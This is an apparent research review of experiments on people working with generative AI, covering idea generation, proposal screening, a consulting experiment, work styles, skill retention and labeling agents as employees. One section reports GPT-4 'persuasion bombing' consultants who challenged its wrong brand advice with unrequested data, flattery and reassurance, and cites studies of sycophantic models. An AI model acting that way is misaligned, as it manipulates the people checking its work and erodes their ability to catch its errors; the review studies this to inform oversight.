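In *Augmented Learning for Joint Creativity in Human-GenAI Co-Creation*, Luna Luan, Yeun Joon Kim and Jing Zhou had people work with generative AI on creative tasks over several rounds. The pairs did not become more creative on their own. According to Business Weekly's *Human input crucial to maximise effectiveness of AI, says new research* (2025), people became less inclined over time to exchange feedback with the AI and refine ideas.

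Creativity began to rise from round to round when the researchers told participants to develop ideas jointly with the AI, by exchanging feedback and improving the ideas they had, instead of generating more. The number of ideas a pair generated was unrelated to how creative the pair was. Kim found this surprising because it contradicts what researchers know about human teams. It makes sense if an AI can supply ideas almost without limit, because another idea then adds little, and it is more useful to find out which of the first few could be made good.

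The finding concerns joint creativity, so it doesn't show whether people got better at improving the AI's ideas or the AI got better at improving theirs. It does show that people left to themselves gradually stopped developing ideas, the step where they had the most to add.

More intensive collaboration can also do harm. Kozminski University's *When working closely with AI backfires*, by the management scholar Aleksandra Przegalińska, describes an experiment she ran with three colleagues. They recruited 221 employees from Germany and the Netherlands, many in technology, consulting and professional services, to come up with a business idea with an AI agent built on GPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half, the agent acted as an equal partner, opening the conversation, offering ideas unprompted and encouraging the person to contribute equally. For the rest, it waited until they addressed it and deferred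 to them. Participants then picked the best idea from the session and wrote a plan for carrying it out.

Independent raters scored the choices people made with the equal partner at 2.76 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.24 for those made with the reserved agent. Przegalińska attributes the difference to divided attention, because people working with the equal partner had to keep track of its suggestions, respond to them and judge ideas all at once, which left them less able to step back and compare them. The difference almost disappeared when the ideas in the session were highly original, perhaps because striking ideas held people's attention despite the interruptions.

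Poor judgment may not account for the whole difference, because the two groups chose from different sets of ideas. The active agent added its own proposals, and these may have been weaker. Suppose one person's session produces ideas worth 2, 3 and 4 points, and another's produces ideas worth 1, 2 and 3. If both pick an idea worth 3, they get the same score, although the second chose perfectly and the first did not. To isolate the choosing, researchers would have to calculate

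loss from choosing = score of the best idea in the set − score of the chosen idea.

Researchers could also give both groups the same ideas and change only how the agent behaves while people choose. The experiment, as Przegalińska describes it, can't fully separate the effect of distraction on people's choices from the effect of a worse list of ideas.

The results for the plans only partly support her advice to keep AI at a distance. Close collaboration also lowered the quality of the plans, but mainly for people who used little of the agent's output. In both groups, people who used its suggestions heavily wrote better plans. This comparison is weaker than the randomized one because people chose how much to use. Still, it fits the pooled experiments, in which people often did worse than a stronger AI because they overrode it. An agent that constantly interrupts someone who then ignores its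 advice distracts them without helping.

### Screening proposals with and without written reasons

Companies often have far more ideas than anyone can examine, so someone has to choose which deserve a closer look. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, studied this step at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. They had 228 people screen 48 real proposals for a health equity challenge. Of the screeners, 72 counted as experts because they worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it, and the other 156 came from the wider community.

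Screeners decided whether each proposal met a minimum standard. Some criteria were objective, meaning screeners could check them against facts, and others called for personal judgment. Each screener was randomly assigned to two of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the proposal, and that recommendation with a written reason.

Screeners using AI were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal. GPT-4's written reasons made no difference when it recommended passing a proposal or failing it on objective grounds. But when it recommended failing a proposal on subjective grounds, which are harder to check against facts, screeners who saw a reason followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often than those who didn't. The experts were as susceptible as the other screeners.

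Seeing the AI's reasons could lead screeners to follow good recommendations more often and bad ones less often, or to follow both more often. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of 3,002 decisions, found that screeners made better decisions with AI than without it, but that the reasons increased compliance without further improving quality. In the latest version of the study, as reported in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not. Screeners who saw reasons were especially likely to accept a recommendation to reject, including when it was wrong, and so turned down more proposals that a panel of experts would have advanced.

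The reasons lowered c, the term in the earlier accuracy condition for the share of the AI's errors that reviewers correct. Lane and colleagues argue that people relied on the persuasive text instead of checking. The text also didn't record how GPT-4 had reached its recommendation. A language model generates the recommendation and the reason by the same process, so it can produce a fluent reason for a bad recommendation as easily as for a good one.

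Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology vendor's article about the study, gives figures that allow a rough estimate of how often the AI changed screeners' decisions. Screeners who saw a recommendation agreed with it about 75% of the time, while those who saw none made the same decision as GPT-4 54% of the time. If no one rejected a recommendation just because it came from the AI, the AI changed about 21% of all decisions. That is nearly half (21/46) of the decisions in which the screener would otherwise have disagreed with it.

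This is far below the 72-point effect that Herdağdelen and colleagues found in the farm trial. The screeners had a rubric, could read the proposal themselves, and had no agent to talk them through the work. But the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. GPT-4's recommendations weren't randomized, so the screeners may have changed their minds because it had noticed a real flaw.

Okoone also reports that overall agreement was about the same with and without reasons. If so, the reasons mostly shifted people towards following recommendations to reject, and an employer who tracked only overall agreement would have missed the change.

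Screeners who clicked more on a recommendation to fail a proposal on objective grounds were more likely to override it, especially when it came with a reason. Closer reading may have exposed mistakes, but screeners who already disagreed may also have clicked around to find support for their view, and the mouse data don't show which happened.

Four experts decided which rejections were "wrong", without reference to whether the project later succeeded. Experts can disagree on subjective criteria, so another panel might have sided with GPT-4 more often. There is still reason to worry about rejections in particular, because a good proposal that is rejected gets no further review, unlike a bad one that passes, and the screener never finds out that the AI's convincing reason was mistaken.

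### Whether picking the final idea keeps people in control

People often defend AI-assisted idea work on the grounds that the AI only proposes and a person decides. The choice is real, but its value depends on what is in the set. Suppose there are n possible directions for a product, which a manager would rank from best to worst after considering them all. An AI presents k of them, and the manager picks the best of those. If the AI's selection has nothing to do with the manager's preferences, the chosen direction will have an average rank of

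(n + 1)/(k + 1).

If there are 20 possible directions and the list includes them all, the manager gets their favourite. If the list includes 5, the manager gets something between their third and fourth favourite on average, which is still quite good. If it includes only 1, which the manager can only approve, the average rank is 10.5, no better than a random draw.

If the 5 options are variations on only 2 directions, the average rank of the best one worsens to 21/3 = 7, though the list is as long as before. Similarity among AI ideas therefore matters for control as well as for creativity. The selection may also be worse than random from the manager's point of view. If the AI consistently leaves out risky ideas and the manager's ten favourites are all risky, the best available choice ranks eleventh at best, however carefully the manager compares the options. An AI given the manager's priorities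 could do much better than random, and a short list would then do little harm.

The experiments partly fit this picture. Hosanagar and Ahn's approvers could reject any proposal, yet their stories were more alike than those of students who had decided on the plot. The right to refuse did not restore the variety that the writers would have brought themselves, because each refusal just led to another proposal from the same source.

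Maier and colleagues' second experiment came closer to a test. People in one group gave a starting idea, chose one of three suggestions the model based on it, and then either kept that choice or took one of two further suggestions. They made more choices than people whose idea the model had rewritten once, but choosing repeatedly from the model's suggestions apparently didn't feel like creating. Their sense of ownership was 1.33 standard deviations below the question group's, while that of the single-rewrite group was only 0.49 below it.

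However, their ideas were about as diverse as the question group's. Choosing repeatedly may have let people's different tastes show, or the model may have offered different suggestions to people who started from different ideas. If their tastes do explain the diversity, they influenced the outcome more than they felt they did. This is the reverse of the farm trial, where analysts felt they owned a recommendation that the agent had largely shaped.

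Screening removes options even more completely. If an AI persuades the screeners at MIT Solve to reject an unusual proposal, the judges in the next round can't choose it. People would still pick the winner, perhaps carefully and without any AI, but only from the proposals that passed the AI-influenced screening.

Researchers could measure the effect of the set of ideas itself by adapting the farm trial's coin toss. They would collect a large pool of ideas, randomly assign people with the same task to see different selections from it, and let them add ideas or ask for a new list. If people shown mostly cautious ideas ended up with more cautious projects than people shown mostly bold ones, the size of the difference would show how much the selection determined the outcome. Researchers could also measure the share of people who went beyond the list. The experiments above can't provide either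 measurement because they varied how the AI behaved, not which ideas it listed.

People working alone also choose from a limited set of ideas, and they tend to get stuck on their first few. The participants who answered GPT-4.1's questions ended up with ideas further from the common ones than their initial ideas. The AI added to their options, and they still had to write the final idea themselves.

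## Field studies in companies: how professionals divide work with AI

Many participants in the idea experiments were students or people recruited online, with little at stake. Several companies have let researchers run experiments on their professionals or record them working with AI. These studies are closer to real jobs, though some used fictional clients, and the best known tested a model from 2023.

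### The Boston Consulting Group experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, published in *Organization Science* in 2026, reports on a 2023 experiment with GPT-4, then the most capable model available. The participants were 758 early-career consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), and good results could earn them recognition that counted towards bonuses.

The researchers asked 385 of the consultants to develop a shoe for a neglected market in 18 steps, such as proposing ten ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. They had confirmed beforehand that GPT-4 could do this well. They asked the other 373 to tell a fictional company's chief executive which of its brands had the most potential for growth, a question they had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without a lot of guidance.

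Each consultant first did a similar task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each one to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents about writing prompts.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompt training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shoe assignment** | | | |
| Tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Quality (1–10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
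| **Brand question** | | | |
| Chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Persuasiveness of the advice (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |

The best-known figures from the experiment mix relative changes with percentage points. On the shoe assignment, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and reached the last one 25.1% faster, both in relative terms. The share of tasks completed rose by about 10 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives the loss on the brand question as "19%", but this is in percentage points, according to the main text. The two groups with GPT-4 averaged about 65% correct, compared with 84.5% for consultants without it, a relative fall of 23%.

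Everyone gained a lot on the shoe assignment, and consultants who had done worse on the first task gained the most. The brand question was harder for GPT-4 because the spreadsheet of sales figures looked complete, but notes from interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the conclusion. Most consultants working alone noticed these details.

In the pooled experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, people with AI usually outperformed both people alone and AI alone on tasks that people did better than AI. Here the consultants were better than GPT-4, but using it still made them worse, possibly because it was very good at supporting tasks such as summarising the figures and writing the advice. This gave the consultants little warning that its analysis was wrong.

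The consultants had formal authority and could have ignored GPT-4. If the estimates are right, access to it led at least 14 in every 100 consultants without prompt training, and about 24 in every 100 with training, to choose a wrong brand when they would otherwise have chosen the right one. The true numbers are higher if GPT-4 also led some consultants to the right brand when they would have been wrong alone. The effect was much smaller than the 72 points in the farm trial, where both options were defensible and the data could not show that the agent was wrong, whereas the consultants had evidence in front of them that GPT-4 was mistaken.

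Consultants who had GPT-4 and training in how to write prompts did worse on the brand question than those who had only GPT-4, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The trained consultants also spent less time on the question. Perhaps the training made them more willing to rely on the tool, but the experiment did not test this.

Graders who had not been told the right answer rated advice written with GPT-4 as more coherent and persuasive than advice written without AI, even when it recommended the wrong brand. By the published estimates, wrong advice written with GPT-4 scored roughly 7 out of 10, and correct advice written without AI scored about 6. Without AI, correct advice scored slightly higher than wrong advice, so a well-argued memo gave a reviewer some evidence that the analysis was right, but this evidence was much weaker when consultants used GPT-4.

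The experiment can't show how often AI misleads consultants, because the researchers deliberately chose a single question that the model would get wrong. It also provides little evidence about which questions current AI would get wrong. The April 2023 version of GPT-4 is several generations old, and a newer model might well connect the interviews with the spreadsheet. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* notes that a new model can bring any given task within AI's abilities. The finding about people may hold for longer. Well-paid professionals, doing familiar work with money at stake, often failed to notice when a normally helpful tool was wrong.

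### Cyborgs, centaurs and self-automators

Averages for "people with GPT-4" combine consultants who worked in very different ways. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) draws on nearly 5,000 exchanges to describe how 244 BCG consultants used GPT-4 to choose a brand. They are almost certainly the same people who had GPT-4 for the brand question in the larger experiment, since that group also numbered 244.

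Candelon and colleagues sorted the ways professionals worked with AI by who decided what to do and who decided how to do it. The researchers had already set the overall question, so deciding what to do meant choosing the steps, such as comparing growth rates or looking for a problem in the interviews.

| | Cyborgs | Centaurs | Self-automators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of consultants | 60% | 14% | 27% |
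| Who decided what to do | The consultant | The consultant | GPT-4 |
| Who decided how | Largely GPT-4 | The consultant | GPT-4 |
| Accuracy | Below centaurs | Highest | Below centaurs |
| Persuasiveness | High | High | Lowest |
| Skills gained, according to the researchers | Working with AI | Knowledge of the subject | None |

Cyborgs used GPT-4 at every stage. They broke the problem into parts, gave GPT-4 a role to play, added data, pointed out contradictions and asked it to check its work. Centaurs did the analysis themselves and asked GPT-4 for specific help. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, gives the example of a consultant who asked how to calculate a market's growth rate over several years, then did the calculation in Excel. Self-automators pasted all the data into one or two prompts and accepted what came back. About 44%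 of them, or around one in eight of all the consultants, submitted GPT-4's output unchanged.

Nobody fell into the fourth possible category, in which the AI chooses the steps and the person works out how to do them. Candelon and colleagues conclude that professionals who give up control over what to work on also tend to give up control over how to do it. This may be partly because GPT-4 could carry out any step it proposed in this setting, whereas a lawyer who lets an AI choose which witnesses to interview still has to conduct the interviews.

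Candelon and colleagues recommend working as a centaur for important decisions that need accuracy. Their results are consistent with that advice but don't establish that the style itself improves accuracy, because the consultants chose their own styles. Someone who already knew how to analyse a brand had less reason to ask GPT-4 for the answer and was also more likely to get it right alone. Confidence, diligence and time pressure could have had similar effects. To isolate the effect of the style, researchers would have to assign it at random.

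There were also only about 34 centaurs (14% of 244). If 70% of them chose the right brand, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way.

The larger experiment's figures imply that 159 of the 244 consultants, or 65%, chose correctly. Because the centaurs did best, the cyborgs and self-automators together must have been right between about 60% of the time, if all 34 centaurs were right, and 65%. Consultants without AI chose correctly 84.5% of the time. The centaurs' advantage may therefore come mainly from working more like the people without AI, at least on the part of the task that GPT-4 got wrong. On the shoe assignment, where GPT-4 was reliable, the same caution might have lowered the quality of their work.

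The prompt training is another complication. Candelon and colleagues say the consultants received no differing instructions about how to work with AI, but only 125 of the 244 in the larger experiment had the training. It could have encouraged people to work as cyborgs, and consultants who received it were less accurate. Because the researchers assigned the training at random, comparing the mix of styles in the trained and untrained groups would show whether it changed how people worked.

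The study's claims about skills are its weakest. The brand question took around half an hour, and interviews and chat records can show that a centaur asked for a formula or that a cyborg tried new prompts, but not whether either could do more a month later. Accounts of the study also differ slightly on the cyborgs' knowledge of the subject. Candelon and colleagues say that cyborgs maintained it, while Walsh, in *3 ways to use AI*, says that they gained little. Both can be true, since half an hour is too short to lose much knowledge.

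Companies often track how much of an AI's output their staff change, but this data doesn't distinguish a cyborg who argues with GPT-4 for twenty minutes and then accepts the revised text from a self-automator who accepts the first draft. Anyone measuring control can tell the two apart by reading the conversation, and perhaps by looking at an earlier version of the consultant's own analysis, if one exists.

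Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh that self-automation is probably more common in ordinary workplaces than the 27% they found, because these consultants were diligent and knew researchers were watching.

### What happened when consultants challenged GPT-4

Some of the consultants questioned the AI's answer, as employers hope they will. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes an analysis of 72 who did. GPT-4's responses defended its recommendation more forcefully the harder the consultants pushed.

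When consultants questioned its answer, GPT-4 first added statistics and arguments for its original conclusion. According to a summary of MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, it gave them large amounts of data and analysis they had not requested. If a consultant kept questioning the answer, GPT-4 apologised, flattered them and promised to be thorough, but still recommended the same brand. After more questions, it also presented itself as a careful analyst, restated the logic of its case and described the work as a partnership. The researchers called this "persuasion bombing".

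Reports of the study give different sample sizes. Stackpole (2026), in the *Harvard Business Review*, mentions 244 consultants, while the newsletter Skills4Good AI reports 132 attempts to check GPT-4's answers. These figures are consistent if 72 of the 244 consultants made all 132 attempts, in which case about seven in ten never challenged GPT-4 in the chat. Some of them presumably checked its work elsewhere, as the centaur with the spreadsheet did, but many of the errors may have remained because nobody questioned them.

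An AI that defends its conclusion when challenged seems to contradict the evidence of sycophancy, but the difference may lie in who states a view first. In the study by Koyuturk and colleagues, people gave GPT-4o their own ranking first, whereas the consultants asked GPT-4 to justify a conclusion it had already reached. GPT-4 could also tell a consultant "You are correct in your assessment" and still keep its recommendation. A person who receives that reply may feel that the AI has taken the objection into account, even though the recommendation is the same.

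The technology writer Stephen Downes (2026) objects that the study tested a model from 2023 and doubts that the brand question had a correct answer. He adds that a business student might reasonably defend an analysis against a professor, and that a model told to validate its answer does what people do when given the same request.

The doubt about the correct answer is the easiest to address. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the brand that the graders had marked as right, which would be unlikely if the choice were a matter of taste. Downes's point about defending an analysis is stronger. Defending an answer under challenge is a fault only if the answer is wrong. An AI that gave up correct answers whenever a user expressed doubt would be worse, and if GPT-4 had been right about the brand, the same replies might have looked like patient explanation. The analysis also classified what GPT-4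 wrote without a comparison group that received neutral replies to its challenges, so it can't show how many consultants gave up the right answer because of the rhetoric.

His point about the model's age is also fair. Developers have changed how their models respond to disagreement several times since 2023, so current models may not follow the same three steps. Later research shows that AI can be very persuasive. Moody's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* reports on conversations that averaged 14 minutes. But changing people's opinions in a debate is different from defending a wrong calculation against someone who is trying to check it.

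*When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) describes research by Cheng and colleagues in which language models endorsed people's actions about 50% more often than other people did, and participants placed more trust in the more flattering models. In an experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, 1,500 people made economic decisions with a measurably sycophantic model. Those who had started with opposite leanings still ended up closer together, which suggests that an AI can flatter its users and still move them towards its own answer. Their answers also became more accurate where a right answer existed, but choices converged less when the researchers made the model more sycophantic.

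When consultants asked GPT-4 whether it was sure, they got more text from the source they were trying to check. Rereading the interviews would have given them independent evidence. The researchers also suggest having a separate AI criticise the first one's output, which would help only if the two don't make the same mistakes.

### One professional with AI or two without

BCG's consultants worked alone, but a study at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble also tested pairs. For a day, 791 professionals worked on real, long-standing problems from their own business units, and the best proposals were to go to the heads of those units. The researchers randomly assigned people to work individually or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side.

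*The Cybernetic Teammate* found that one person with AI did as well as a pair without it. Research staff working without AI leaned towards technical solutions and commercial staff towards commercial ones, but people from both groups produced more balanced proposals when they used AI.

An employer who takes this result as a reason to replace the second person with AI would lose a colleague from another department who also checks the work. For example, a chemist working alone might get a sales forecast for a new detergent from an AI. The forecast would make the proposal more balanced, but the chemist may not notice that it is unrealistic, whereas a commercial colleague might see the problem at once. People working alone with AI may therefore catch the fewest errors in the parts of the work where AI adds most. The experiment measured the proposals' overall quality, so it can't show whether people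 working alone let more of the AI's errors through.

People kept more influence over selection, although the AI had helped determine which ideas they could choose from. When the researchers looked at each stage of the work separately, they found that AI mainly improved the ideas people generated and did little to improve how accurately they picked the best ones.

Participants with AI also reported more positive emotions, such as excitement, and fewer negative ones than people working alone without it. This removes one of the usual reasons to prefer a human teammate. It may also make it harder to notice what is missing, since people who enjoyed the session have no particular reason to seek a second opinion.

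The study had no AI-only group, so it is unclear how much the professionals added to what the model would have proposed from the same brief. The pairs also had only a day together. Colleagues who have worked together for years might have done better than one person with AI, or they might have argued less and done worse.

One day is also too short for a company to reorganise around the tool. Marginal Revolution's *AI and time allocation* (2025) reproduces the abstract of a six-month experiment in which a random half of 6,000 workers in several industries received generative AI in their email, document and meeting software. Those who used it spent three fewer hours on email each week, 25% less, and seemed to finish documents somewhat faster. The saving on email averaged 1.4 hours across everyone with access, which implies that just under half of them used the tool. Time in meetings did not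 change significantly.

The researchers' explanation is that people can change how they write emails on their own but need their colleagues' agreement to change how they meet. If so, AI entered individual work faster than it entered group decision-making. Time records can't confirm this, because a team might spend the same hour in a meeting as before but use it to approve a plan that an AI wrote.

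### Directing agents and vetting their drafts

Newer AI agents carry out whole tasks, and people increasingly direct them and check the results. CollabSkill, a 2026 evaluation by Shao and colleagues described by Riva and colleagues, had professionals do tasks from their own occupations with one of five agents, in 386 sessions. The most skilled quarter of workers did better with an agent than the agent did alone in 74% of comparisons, while the least skilled quarter did so in 27%.

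These figures suggest that an employer could get better results from the agent alone than from the agent with a weak supervisor. But the researchers estimated each worker's skill from the same results, which exaggerates the gap. Someone who happened to do well in these sessions would count as skilled, and those same sessions would then count as evidence that skilled workers outperform agents. Testing skill separately before the sessions would avoid this.

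Results were better when workers clarified the goal of the task, but the number of exchanges with the agent made no clear difference. This fits Licklider's view that setting goals is the person's most important contribution, and is another reason not to treat a long conversation as proof that the worker is in control. Less skilled workers also came to trust the agents more after using them. If that trust makes them check less, the workers least able to find an agent's mistakes may also look for them least often.

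The participants were online workers in the United States and an automated system graded their results, so a company's own staff might work differently. Some companies have already given the checking role to junior employees. Fortune (2025) describes a law firm where junior lawyers used to spend days researching and writing memos. Now AI writes the drafts, which a lawyer named Kercher called mostly better, and the junior lawyers check the facts and edit the text. They are still responsible for the accuracy of every citation.

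Kercher also said that the most senior lawyers often get the most value from AI because they know what to ask for. They learned this partly by writing memos themselves, before lawyers used AI for drafting. Researchers have begun to test whether today's associates can learn it by checking drafts.

### Whether people keep the skill to check

The studies so far measured how well people worked while they had AI. Riva and colleagues examined what people can do without it, in a review whose search ended in October 2026. They distinguish assisted performance from retained competence because a person can produce better work with AI and still be no better, or even worse, when it is unavailable. Retained competence matters to an employer who relies on people to catch an AI's errors, even if the AI is always available.

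The table shows the main experiments and one staggered rollout to customer support staff, in which employees received the AI at different times.

| Setting | With AI | Afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1,222 people doing arithmetic and reading tasks | About ten minutes with an assistant | Solved fewer problems and gave up more often than people who never had it |
| Nearly 1,000 secondary school students learning mathematics | Practice grades 48% higher | Exam results 17% lower |
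| 52 software developers learning a programming library | Slightly faster, but not reliably so | About 50% on a quiz, compared with 67% |
| Undergraduates learning an unfamiliar topic | Used ordinary generative AI | Test scores 0.27 standard deviations higher, and still higher a week later |
| 5,172 customer support staff | Resolved 15% more issues an hour | Kept part of the gain when the AI was down |
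| 133 patent lawyers over three months | Drafts 0.38 standard deviations better at 90 days | Seniors 0.45 standard deviations better at reviewing drafts, juniors no better on average |

The results conflict, probably partly because people used the AI for different things. The best evidence for this comes from the school experiment, which also tested a version of the AI tutor that gave hints instead of solutions. That version largely avoided the loss in exam results. In the ten-minute experiments, people who had asked for answers did worse afterwards than those who had asked for hints.

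Similarly, developers who asked follow-up questions or requested explanations retained more than those who just had the AI write code, according to Anthropic, whose researchers ran the experiment. Like the consultants, the developers chose how to use the AI, so the more curious ones may have been better learners anyway. Anthropic's summary puts the overall loss at 17%, but this figure is also in percentage points. Developers without AI scored 67%, so the relative fall is about a quarter.

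Some of these tests also took place very soon after the AI was removed. People who have just spent ten minutes with an assistant may do badly because they are annoyed to lose it or need a moment to adjust. A real loss of skill would still be there a week later. Riva and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe the evidence on lasting effects as limited.

Learning a new skill also differs from keeping an existing one. The students and developers were just starting to learn, when practice matters most. The evidence from working professionals in the customer support study is more encouraging. The AI was trained on messages from the company's best performers, and with its help the least experienced staff resolved 30% more issues. They kept some of this improvement when the AI was down, so they seem to have learned from its suggestions. The study doesn't show whether they became better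 at recognising a bad suggestion.

A study of colonoscopies suggests the opposite. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced an AI detection system. Afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the examinations the same clinics did without the system. The doctors may have lost some of the habit of looking. But the study did not assign the system at random, and the patients or the doctors' workloads may have changed at the same time. The system was also a non-generative image detector, so the result may not apply to people who check text.

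The Midwest Frontier AI blog post *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes a University of Minnesota study that found no erosion of legal reasoning on certain tasks. The researchers warned that harm might appear with longer use. The blogger had commented on a draft of the study.

The patent trial is the most relevant to the law firm's question because it followed practising lawyers for three months and then tested them on a form of checking. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, reports that the economist David Autor and six Google researchers recruited 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms. The registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, describes a design in which lawyers drafted sections of patents and criticised existing drafts, and raters scored the results without knowing who had used AI.

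AI improved drafting by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90. Junior lawyers (less than seven years of experience) gained more than senior ones. At 90 days, all the lawyers also reviewed and marked up a draft without AI. *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for AI developers, gives the results of this review by experience. Seniors who had been using AI did 0.45 standard deviations better than seniors who had not. Juniors who had been using it did no better on average than other juniors, but their scores varied more.

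On average, the juniors who used AI kept pace in skill with those who had worked without it for the same three months. AI may have improved their drafts without making them better lawyers, but the trial gives no sign that it kept them from gaining skill they would otherwise have gained. The seniors' result is more encouraging. They may have had enough experience to notice what was good or bad in the AI's drafts and to learn from each one. *The Institutional Window* models skill loss by assuming that people learn only when they work through the AI's failures, which may be too pessimistic for experts.

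Neither reading of the juniors' result is secure, because only 24 juniors took the unaided test, 17 who had worked with AI and 7 who had not. With groups this small, the margin of error is about 0.9 standard deviations either way. The trial would probably have missed a gain as large as the seniors', or a loss of the same size. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed everything, and if those who disliked the AI or were short of time dropped out more often, the groups may no longer have been comparable. Google paid for the trial and supplied the tool.

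The wider spread among the juniors could mean that some learned a lot from the AI's drafts while others stopped thinking about them, much as the centaurs and self-automators differed at BCG. If so, an average near zero would combine gains for some juniors with losses for others. A law firm that has its associates check AI drafts would need to know which associates are in each group, and it could find out by occasionally giving them a flawed draft to correct without AI.

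## Experiments that change the arrangement: labels, protocols, training and checking aids

The consultants at BCG chose their own way of working with AI. In other experiments, researchers assign the arrangement by varying what a company calls its AI, which procedure or training its staff receive, or what people must do before they can accept the AI's answer.

### Calling the AI an employee

Some companies give an AI agent a name, a job title and a place on the organisation chart. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), from Boston University and BCG, surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 23% reported that their company listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. The researchers then tested whether such labels change how carefully managers check work.

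About a week after the survey, the managers received five documents with errors built in, and had 20 minutes to review as many as they could. Human resources managers got job descriptions and finance managers got budgets. Everyone in a field got the same documents, but a randomly assigned introduction said that the manager had drafted them with an AI tool, that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had drafted them, or that a human employee called Alex had. Only 857 of the 1,261 managers took part in this second stage. The analysis covers the 813 who passed an attention check, and 713 of them submitted reviews that the researchers could score.

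The score combines precision, the share of a manager's flags that marked real errors, with recall, the share of the real errors that the manager flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The average manager did about as well as one who flags six passages in documents containing ten errors and is right about four of them. That gives a precision of 0.67, a recall of 0.40 and an F1 of 0.50.

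| | All managers: "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" | Firms with AI on the chart: "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Share of errors caught | 41% | 0 points | 37% | −7 points |
| Asked for further review when it could cost them | 46% | +2 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility placed on themselves | 59% | −1.5 points | 51% | −9 points |
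| Responsibility placed on the AI | 14% | +3 points | 19% | +8 points |

Across all managers, the AI employee label made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes. The margin of error for the share of errors caught is about 4 percentage points either way, so a small effect is still possible. About a quarter of the managers in the AI tool group could not correctly say afterwards who had drafted the documents, which would have made any real effect look smaller.

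Managers whose own companies list AI agents on an org chart did respond to the label. When they believed ALEX-3 had written the documents, they caught about 30% of the errors, compared with 37% when they believed they had used a tool. They also placed more of the responsibility on the AI when they believed ALEX-3 was the writer. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, describes a manager whose company has an agent named Kevin. When errors occur, people there ask why Kevin made a mistake.

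### How far to trust the subgroup

The researchers also assigned the labels at random within this subgroup, so the comparison is fair, but the sample is small. If managers in the subgroup were as likely as others to return for the second stage, there were about 190 of them, or a little over 60 for each introduction. The effect on F1 in this subgroup differed from the effect on other managers by 8.4 points, and the published standard error implies a p-value of about 0.03. With so few people, a difference had to be at least about 7.6 points to reach the usual threshold for significance. If the true difference were 4 points, the study would either have found no significant difference or overestimated its size.

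Wiles and colleagues also compared several outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely. A common correction for five outcomes would require each p-value to be below 0.01. The increase in requests for review meets this threshold (p ≈ 0.004), but the fall in error detection does not.

The researchers registered their outcomes in advance, but they do not say in the March 2026 draft that they also registered this subgroup. Their reason for singling it out is that managers will take the idea of an AI employee seriously only if their company does. They also split the managers by daily AI use, industry and company size, and conclude that none of these splits reproduces the pattern. Company size complicates this a little, because the label shifted about 5.5 points of responsibility to the AI in smaller companies and almost none in large ones, even though large companies are more likely to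 list AI agents on a chart.

Even if the subgroup effect is real, it doesn't show that putting an AI on the chart weakens oversight. The companies chose whether to do so, and those that did differed in other ways, such as having more junior managers on average. To test this, researchers would have to persuade some companies, chosen at random, to add their agents to the chart.

Besides the label, the introductions differed in how long managers had supposedly worked with the AI. Managers in the tool group read that they had recently started using the tool, while those introduced to ALEX-3 read that it had worked for them for six months. A manager might reasonably check less closely after six months of acceptable work, whatever the company calls the drafter.

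The increase in requests for further review is less worrying than it looks. O’Donnell (2026) argues in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* that passing the work on defeats the purpose of using an agent to save time, but asking for another reviewer was often the right choice under the experiment's incentives. Almost everyone asked when there was no penalty for asking, so the researchers tied the decision to reward tickets. Managers who asked gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. The average manager caught well under half. In the subgroup, the share of managers whose decision about asking matched their performance rose from roughly 51% with the tool label to 68% with the AI employee label. Managers who saw the AI employee label checked less well, but they were better at recognising that somebody else should look.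 Whether the company loses by this depends on how carefully the next person checks.

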